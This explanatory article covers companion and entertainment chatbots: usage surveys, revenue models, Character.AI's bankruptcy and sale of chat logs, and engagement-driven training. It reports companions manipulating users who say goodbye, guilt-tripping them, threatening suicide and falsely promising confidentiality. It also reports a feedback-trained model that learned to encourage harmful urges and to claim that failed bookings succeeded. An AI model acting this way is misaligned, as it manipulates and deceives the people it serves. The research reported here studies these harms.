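# Safety and ethics of AI systems designed for companionship and entertainment

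## What are companion and entertainment AI systems, and who uses them?

Companion AI is software that a company offers to people as a friend, partner, mentor or character with whom they can have a continuing relationship. It belongs to a broader group of AI systems that people use mainly for enjoyment. This group also includes talking toys, video-game characters that improvise their lines, and programs that generate songs, pictures or stories for amusement. Most of the systems that talk run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, so it can write a plausible reply to almost anything.

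Companion and entertainment AI systems share a purpose, which is to provide an experience people want for its own sake. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet can check afterwards whether the formula works, but someone who spends an evening talking with a simulated boyfriend has no comparable result to check. Developers have much the same problem, so they tend to measure how long people talk and whether they return the next day.

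### Types of system

A dedicated companion app gives each user one partner. The best known is Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka released in 2017. The user names the character, picks its looks and may talk to it for years. Role-play platforms such as Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz instead host huge catalogues of characters, which users mostly write themselves, and one person might talk to several very different characters in the same hour. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) scanned 110 companion platforms and found products aimed at care, at transactional companionship and at what it calls mating-oriented companionship.

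They also judged that most relationships of this sort are still with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which are built for many tasks but which some people also use for companionship. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, concludes that lawmakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people use as companions, since the risks come from the same technology and design features. That probably goes a little too far, since the report also says that dedicated companions carry heightened risks, but the distinction does seem to be getting weaker.

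In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 prompts to 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, which means presenting itself as a social partner that has feelings, shares confidences and is interested in forming a bond. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact rate, because each model gave only one reply per prompt and GPT-4.1 was the only judge.

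### From ELIZA to the language model

Histories of these systems usually start in 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. It scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, changed "my" to "your", and fitted the result into a template, without understanding any of it. A remark about someone's mother might prompt a question about the rest of the family. When ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase like "please go on".

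Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a computer program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*).

People confided in ELIZA, a keyword matcher, partly because of the role it played. Weizenbaum had written its script to imitate a psychotherapist of the school that repeats patients' words back to them, so a vague reply looked like attentive listening and the user filled in the meaning. A more general explanation comes from "computers are social actors", a theory that the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. As Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe it, people treat a machine socially when it gives social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and seems to be the source of its messages rather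 than a channel for someone else's. ELIZA met both conditions, while a phone fails the second, however much its owner uses it. Neither condition requires the user to believe that the machine is a person, and the secretary evidently didn't. Nass's group also found that people prefer computers that flatter them, a result that has held up fairly well.

For decades afterwards, chatbots had longer scripts but were not much more capable. Microsoft's Xiaoice, launched in China in 2014, was an early attempt at a mass-market program for long emotional conversations, and Replika followed. Language models then made fluent conversation easier to produce. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. By 2024 it was reporting 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's request volume.

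Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues say people look for three things in a relationship: each side affects the other, neither is replaceable, and the past carries over into the present. A chatbot that starts from nothing in every session can't easily provide any of these, and much of the engineering in a modern companion is meant to hide that limitation.

### How a companion is put together

Companies build companion and entertainment AI systems on a language model, which they either train themselves or get from another developer. The model draws each word from a range of likely ones, so the same message can get different replies, and the developers don't know in advance what those replies will be.

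Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case conversations in the style the company wants. They usually add learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's replies. The developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like a new reply. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. A company with millions of users can train a reward model on users' behavior instead of paid raters' judgments, using signals such as whether people answer a message or close the app.

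At this point the system can hold a conversation, but it has no particular character. Its persona, including a name, a history and a way of speaking, typically comes from written instructions that the software places before every conversation and that the user normally never sees. The model then continues the text in character. Writing these instructions takes minutes and no technical skill, which explains how role-play platforms got so many characters. Users of ordinary assistants do something similar. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of Americans who use chatbots for personal or social purposes or for fun. Of those surveyed, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had given it a name.

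Chatbots remember users largely through stored text. The language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to save the past and feed it back in. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues built a simple version for a four-week trial of friendlier and colder chatbots. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised the user's facts, preferences and emotions, along with any advice the chatbot had given and anything it had claimed about itself. Weekly summaries condensed the daily ones, and the software added all of them to the chatbot's instructions. Asked on a scale of 0 to 100 whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants with the memory system averaged 83.6 and those without it 33.0. Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory, the friendlier versions seemed about 13 points more personalised than the colder ones.

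Some systems then have the language model write several candidate replies, score each one with the reward model, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. This can change a chatbot's behaviour a good deal without any retraining, and the effect depends on what the reward model predicts. If it predicts whether the user will write back, the user gets the reply rated most likely to keep the conversation going.

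The last components are filters, separate programs that check the user's message, the reply or both. A filter might block sexual content for a child's account, or show a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. Filters are one kind of guardrail, a general term for any measure that blocks, redirects or limits harmful behaviour. Rules in the persona instructions and daily time limits are also guardrails.

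Companies judge these products largely by engagement, measured in messages, minutes or sessions, and by retention, the share of users who return after a given number of days. Churn is the loss of users. Engagement and retention are proxies for whether the product benefits its users, which is harder to measure. One well-known way such proxies fail is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. People tend to rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings makes a model more likely to agree.

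Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what they ought to do, is harder with companions. Alignment research has often assumed that people's preferences are fixed before they use a system. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that they aren't, and that a long relationship with a chatbot can change the preferences its developers are trying to satisfy.

### How many people use them

Before their trial began, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked its 2,028 UK participants about their use of AI. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and race, but it came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, so it probably leans towards people who are comfortable online.

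The same paper reports that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. These are shares of the participants who reported some such use, not of all 2,028, and participants could choose more than one product, according to a chart note in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that worked on the study. A third of the sample reported such use, so less than 2% of the whole sample used companionship AI for this. A later British survey found a similar pattern. In December 2025, 31% of regular users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority talked to characters on apps like Replika, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

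The strongest sample of American adults is in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 members of the Pew Research Center's standing panel in February 2026 and weighted the results to represent all US adults. About half of US adults use chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 25% of all adults use them for fun or entertainment, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

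The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University gives a far higher figure, classing 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". But its definition includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Amusement probably accounts for much of the 27%, which is close to Pew's figure for recreational use. Only 8% of the Center's "companion users" had tried Character.AI, or about 2% of internet-using adults. Two quite different surveys in two countries therefore put use of dedicated companion products at around one adult in fifty.

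Estimates for teenagers also vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. The most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions, comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers. The survey told respondents that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count, and it counted a single try, so the figure is nearly useless for estimating how many teenagers have a Replika. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a much lower finding from Pew, that 16% of US teens use AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

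Newer surveys haven't closed the gap. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is broad enough that it would presumably include a 17-year-old who told NPR she has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed.

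Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) used narrower questions in a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 13% did so at least weekly. The weekly figure is close to Pew's 12%, and one in eight is a reasonable guess for the share of young Americans who regularly discuss their feelings with AI. Only 5% of all the children would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, compared with 56% who would go to a trusted adult and 32% who would go to a friend.

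### What they say they use them for

In the same survey, 89% of the children who use AI did so for entertainment, and 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it.

Adults see their AI companions in different ways. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 adult companion users, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Of these users, 38% sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. While 31% consider their chatbot a friend, 53% don't, and 15% say it's more complicated than that. One respondent wrote that AI was "my only real buddy that won't betray me", and another compared it to a calculator.

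Privacy from other people is a recurring theme, and Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have wanted it too. In that survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell anyone else. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, an account of research on young adults, reports that 68% of those who regularly chat with a romantic AI companion said talking to it about their feelings was easier than talking to real people.

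However, young people who use chatbots don't always enjoy them much. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. By age 13, 73% had used a chatbot or companion, but only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users said they enjoyed it "a lot". This was the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. Many of them were presumably thinking of homework help, which children may use without enjoying it. The institute also suggests that teenagers feel ambivalent about using AI at all.

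## How do the makers earn money, and what does that reward?

Companion apps earn most of their money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. This income depends on whether people renew a plan, buy more messages or stay long enough to see another advertisement, and people who do one of these don't always do the others.

### What each source of income rewards

An app that shows advertisements can earn a little more from every extra minute of use, whether or not the user is glad to have stayed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps. At the time, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and all six apps except Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium add-ons.

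Under a flat subscription, the company receives the same fee from someone who chats for ten minutes a month as from someone who chats for two hours a day, but the second person costs far more to serve because the model has to compute every reply. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) includes these computing costs among the financial pressures on companion apps.

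An app funded by subscriptions profits from longer conversations only if they make people more likely to renew, because each reply adds to computing costs while the fee stays the same. Suppose a subscriber pays a monthly fee *p* and sends *m* messages a month, each of which costs the company *k* to answer, and that a share *c* of subscribers cancel every month. The average subscriber then stays for 1/*c* months and is worth (*p* − *km*)/*c* in total. With a fee of $10, computing costs of $3 and 10% of subscribers cancelling each month, that comes to $70. If people talk more and computing costs rise to $4, the figure falls to $60 at the same cancellation rate, and the company comes out ahead only if monthly cancellations drop below about 8.6%. With advertising, each message also brings in money, so an app funded that way gains from longer conversations whenever the advertisements earn more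 than the computing costs.

These numbers are invented, but De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of video games and still lose a large share of their users over the long run.

In-app purchases reward a company when users want something badly enough to pay for it immediately. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, so that she had to win him back. Her app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. She used them up quickly during these arguments and then had to pay for more.

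People also pay for things they value. A 20-year-old in the same study, whose companion talked with him about being autistic, thought his $40 was well spent because the conversations helped his mental health. Payment is probably a better sign of benefit than time spent, but it is an imperfect one, as the woman who bought extra messages to end a quarrel shows.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

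The interests of the user and the company are easiest to tell apart when the user wants to leave and the company would gain if they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues therefore studied farewells. They first searched past conversations for 60 parting phrases, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", to check whether people say goodbye to software at all. At least one phrase appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier trial of a companion built on GPT-4. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

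For the main audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user and collected 200 replies to its goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o made small talk for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They agreed on nearly all the replies, and the researchers counted only those.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish. The usually quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31.2%. The abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as "real", although software wrote the user's side of every conversation.

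Most conversations contain no explicit goodbye, so users would see these replies less often than the averages might suggest. If people on the five commercial apps say goodbye about as often as in the older data, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell. Someone who talks to a companion every evening would still get such a reply a couple of times a month.

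The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and a few replies used more than one. The most common, found in 34% of these replies, was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the chatbot implied that the user's departure would hurt it, sometimes by claiming that it existed only for the user. In 20%, it pressed the user with questions that would feel rude to leave unanswered. In 16%, it tempted the user with a reason to stay, such as a selfie they might want to see, which the researchers call a fear-of-missing-out hook. In 13%, it forbade the user to go or described itself physically holding them back, and in 3% it carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

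Five commercial apps are too few to show whether selling users' time to advertisers encourages this behaviour. The two apps with the highest rates both carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest. Replika and Character.AI, which didn't show advertisements at the time, fell in between.

### Why people stay

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4, and 1,161 adults chatted with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. One was a neutral goodbye, and the other five used the tactics from the audit, except ignoring the farewell. Participants could click a button to leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for extra time, but the researchers didn't tell them in advance.

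All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The strongest was the hook, in which Jessie replied that it wanted to say one more thing "before you go". People who got this reply sent 3.60 further messages on average, nearly 16 times the 0.23 sent after the neutral goodbye, and stayed about six times as long, for 98 seconds against 16. The paper's headline figure of 14 times seems to be only the increase over the neutral reply. Part of the effect comes from the wording, since anyone who wants to hear the one more thing has to write back at least once.

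Participants then rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people chatting. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, so they were probably writing short, sharp objections. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The questionnaire measured enjoyment by asking whether it would be fun or pleasant to continue.

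Analyses like this depend on correlations between what people feel and what they do, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment itself. The next experiment gives firmer support. A nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook made people stay longer, and it worked equally well after both lengths of conversation. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

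Many people who wrote back after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations. In about 75%, participants repeated that they were going, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening.

Spending an extra minute and a half with an unfamiliar chatbot is a small harm, if it is a harm at all. The participants were also paid to take part and were told to say goodbye. Nobody has yet published an experiment on people who get such replies from the same companion for months. Guilt might well affect them more than it affected the participants after 15 minutes.

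### Whether the market corrects it

A company that pesters users when they try to leave might lose them, and then competition would discourage the practice without regulation. De Freitas and colleagues had some reason to expect this. After the first Jessie experiment, participants went on Reddit to call the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one said it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

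In the last experiment, 1,137 American adults read a short farewell exchange from a fictional app called Companiona. They rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and how legally liable the company should be. The table shows these ratings beside the effects on use from the first Jessie experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) | Perceived liability (0–100) |
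|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 | 58.0 |
| "Before you go" hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 | 63.8 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8* | 76.0* |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2* | 60.7 |
| Complaining it's too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 | 65.8* |
| Pleading not to be left | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0* | 75.7* |

*An asterisk marks a rating that differs reliably from the one for the neutral goodbye. All the differences in messages and seconds are reliable.*

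Some tactics carry a commercial risk. Pleading and physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit, warn others and think that somebody should sue the company. The hook had none of these effects, even though it was by far the best at keeping people in the conversation. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't mind enough to leave.

A company that tested how its replies affect both engagement and churn would therefore have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the hook. Competition would make the manipulation more agreeable but might not make it less common.

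These are also the stated intentions of people who had never used the app and had nothing to lose by leaving it. Actual users may find leaving much harder. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to leave the app Kindroid but couldn't stick to it, because his companions' moving faces seemed so lifelike. Another planned to delete hers once her exams were over, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything".

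### Deceptive patterns in a relationship

Companions can also pressure users at times other than farewells. A deceptive pattern is a design that gets people to do what serves the product rather than themselves, such as a button for declining a discount that reads "No, I like paying full price". In their September 2026 paper, Chen and Hiniker propose a category called relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. For example, a user might stay up late to comfort a chatbot that acts jealous, as a good partner would, and the company benefits.

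The idea comes from interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats in a diary with prompts such as a bedtime conversation.

Participants described companions that rushed the relationship, in one case with something like a marriage proposal. Other companions asked users for care. When a man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. One woman spent her mornings swearing to her AI boyfriend that she really loved him, because he kept asking and wouldn't accept her answer.

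In the worst case, a possessive character on Character.AI insulted a young woman, objected to her party dress and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman hadn't read. She told the researchers that the threat left her scared to try an AI relationship again.

A sample of sixteen people can show that these things happen, but not how often. A few had posted publicly about their relationships and may be unusually committed users. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share, and the stigma of dating an AI may have affected who volunteered and what they disclosed.

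Chen and Hiniker's definition is also difficult to apply, because it depends on whose interests a behaviour serves. The researchers could see what the chatbots wrote, but not the companies' accounts or instructions, so their claim that companions "are designed to hold onto their users" goes beyond their evidence. At least five of the sixteen relationships were with general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. If those users paid a flat fee or nothing, a chatbot that pressed them to keep talking may well have cost the company money. The study's clearest link between a companion's behaviour and its maker's income is the argument that ended at a paywall, which comes from one participant.

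### Design or accident

People outside the companies don't know whether anyone chose these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues say the manipulative farewells could come from developers' written instructions, from training a model to increase engagement, or from fine-tuning for some other purpose. They don't know whether the designers are aware of the farewells.

In the audit, the replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, so they were part of the apps' default behavior and didn't depend on a long relationship. Flourish produced none, which suggests that a developer can avoid such replies, but doesn't show that the other developers wanted them.

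Other details make a deliberate scheme look less likely. On role-play platforms, a character that a user wrote as a jealous lover will probably object when somebody leaves. Language models are also trained on a great deal of romantic fiction, which could produce the same behaviour without commercial pressure. Chai, whose engineers trained its chatbots to keep conversations going, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps. Around a third of the manipulative replies used pleading or restraint, the tactics that put people off most in the later experiment. A company that had tested those tactics would probably not have chosen them.

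Probably, much of this behaviour emerged without anyone planning it, and companies paid by the minute or the message had little reason to look for it. The companies' instructions to their models, training records and internal test results could show whether that is right. The cause also affects how hard the problem is to fix, since a developer can delete an instruction in minutes, but behaviour learned in training is harder to remove.

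### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI ran out of money despite very high engagement. The platform has 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

Investors had expected that attention to become valuable. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round that valued Character.ai at $1 billion, as Koebler (2026) recounts in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In August 2024 Google rehired the company's two founders and licensed its technology. In 2025 Disney sent a letter demanding that the platform stop using Disney characters without permission. Early in 2026 the company settled several lawsuits by families who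 blamed its chatbots for teenagers' suicides or self-harm.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a form of US bankruptcy that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports the same explanation from its chief executive. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that high costs, along with potential liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

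It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. Koebler reports that legal costs were enormous, but that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company had also tried to make the product cheaper to run, but this hadn't been enough.

Koebler concludes from this that the economics of AI don't work, but one company is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Character.AI had unusually heavy legal trouble, and Replika, which is older, hasn't gone the same way. The case better supports a narrower conclusion, that two hours a day of someone's attention can cost a company more than it earns. A company in that position can charge more, show more advertisements or spend less on each reply, and none of these gives it a reason to care whether the two hours helped the user.

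### The sale of the chats

Character.AI also had four years of chat records to sell, in which users had told its characters about their lives. A coalition of state attorneys general counts more than 21 million American accounts with chat histories, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Many users had reason to think these conversations were private, because the chatbots told them so. The Justice Department's filing quotes a chatbot calling itself "a safe, confidential space" when a user asks whether anyone else will see the conversation. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". A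 language model can produce such assurances without having information about what the company does with its records. The department's lawyers found the privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the company to sell at least some of the chats.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November 2026, was the first buyer to come forward for Character.AI. It offered $10 million for the app and its users' data. The contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of going ahead.

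Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. The court has ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent privacy expert, to review any transfer of user data, according to the North Carolina attorney general's statement in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a much higher bid. The Character.AI team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts its value at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar for each American account, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney will pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property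 and for certain legal claims.

Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running, and the records have to move with it so that people can still reach their characters and old conversations. This is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose a companion they had talked to for years. But anyone who wants to keep their companion has to accept a new owner for everything they told it. Users who object can delete their accounts.

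The company has also agreed not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. How well this protects children depends on how accurately Character.AI knows its users' ages, because the sale could still include the account and data of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult. The court has not yet approved either deal. It has set hearings for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of that month.

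## How does training a system to please its users make it harmful?

A company can also use chat records like Character.AI's to train a chatbot to write more of the replies that people answer. If people answer flattering and clinging replies more often, training makes those replies more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Optimising a proxy

Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning, which makes replies like the model's high-scoring ones more likely. The score might be a thumbs-up from the user, a reward model's prediction, or whether the user wrote back. Each is a proxy for how much good the reply did.

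A chatbot trained on a score that comes from its users can raise that score by giving more useful or entertaining replies. It can also change what users believe or how they feel until they approve of replies that did them no good. Training reinforces both behaviors because it uses only the score. A user who keeps writing because the conversation cheers her up can send as many messages as one who keeps writing because the chatbot said it would be hurt if she left.

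*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem is built into reinforcement learning, because a system trained to maximise a signal has an incentive to influence whatever produces it. The model needn't want anything for this to happen. Training tries out random variations and keeps the ones that score well, including any manipulative replies that do.

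With light training, most of the gain in the score may come from better replies that repeat themselves less or stay in character. Those improvements eventually run out, and influencing the user is one of the remaining ways to raise it.

### Chai's method

The companion company Chai Research has described in detail how it trained the chatbot in its role-play app, Chai, for engagement (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The chatbot was GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), which is tiny by current standards. The engineers fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

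They then needed to know which replies people found engaging. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took the answer from users' behaviour. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and are more likely to come back. Their main measure was mean conversation length:

MCL = (|*C*₁| + |*C*₂| + … + |*C*ₘ|) / *m*

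Here |*C*| is the number of messages the user sent in one conversation, and *m* is the number of conversations. If three conversations contain 3, 5 and 22 messages, the mean is 10. The longest conversation contains 22 of the 30 messages, so a few people who can't stop talking can raise the average as much as many people having slightly better conversations.

To train a reward model, the engineers had to turn this measure into a label for each reply. They counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. In a conversation with six replies and *K* = 2, the labels look like this:

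| Chatbot's reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the user sent afterwards | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Label (1 = engaging) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The formula printed in the paper gives reply 5 both labels, so the table follows the definition in words.)

The reward model learned to predict these labels. For a reply *r*, its score *R*(*r*) is the estimated probability that the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far. Chai used these scores to pick the best of *N* candidate replies, usually four, a technique called best-of-*N* sampling:

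*r*\* = argmax *R*(*r*), over *r* in {*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ}, with *n* = *N*

Suppose a user writes that she ought to get some sleep, and the chatbot generates four possible replies. In this invented example, a plain good night scores 0.31, a promise to ask about her interview tomorrow scores 0.44, a question about her day scores 0.72, and a hint at a secret scores 0.85. Under Chai's actual rule, the chatbot sends the highest-scoring reply, so she sees the hint at a secret and not the good night.

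The labels don't reflect why a conversation ended. If the user in the table stopped because she had work in the morning, replies 5 and 6 still count as failures, however kind they were. A reward model trained on millions of such endings could easily learn to give lower scores to replies that let people leave. This is an inference from the labelling rule rather than a finding, and Chai's fairly low rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit is some evidence against it.

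### What Chai's tests found

Chai tested its reward models by randomly assigning live users to a chatbot with or without one. Irvine and colleagues report in their abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer and that retention rose by more than 30%. In the experiments they describe in detail, the largest gain in conversation length is about 54%, which includes the effect of switching to a better chatbot. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with one result still given as an improvement of "X%".

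One experiment compared three reward models over thirty days. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. All figures are relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
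|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. The experiment that produced the 30% gain in retention made conversations only about 17% longer, although the abstract says that longer conversations translate into higher retention. Conversation length and retention are both commercial proxies, but a company that had optimised length alone would have kept fewer of its users.

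The objective did not measure whether the conversations benefited users. The closest measure was a star rating, which the app requested for about 5% of replies. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, so the ratings contained little information, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by 10% at most. A star rating also records only how someone felt about one reply when they read it.

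Users probably still benefited from being spared replies they would have rejected, and this may explain much of the rise in retention. But Chai could not tell from its data whether a gain came from this improvement or from making people feel guilty about leaving.

Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added only 5. A company with a large archive of conversations therefore has an advantage that a better-equipped newcomer can't easily match. Choosing among sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but it took four times as much computing, and Chai kept using four.

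Best-of-*N* sampling is also a fairly weak form of optimisation, since it can only choose among replies the chatbot already generates. Chai's engineers planned to go further by retraining the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. The labels would then come from people whose habits earlier versions of the chatbot had already shaped.

### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams and Carroll tested what stronger optimisation can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. In total, they used 128,000 different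 conversation openings across four settings.

In the therapy setting, users described a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs again, and rated the chatbot highly when it supported the urge. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, sometimes with practical tips. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view it inferred from the user's question, however extreme.

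In the booking setting, the chatbot's tool for buying tickets always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

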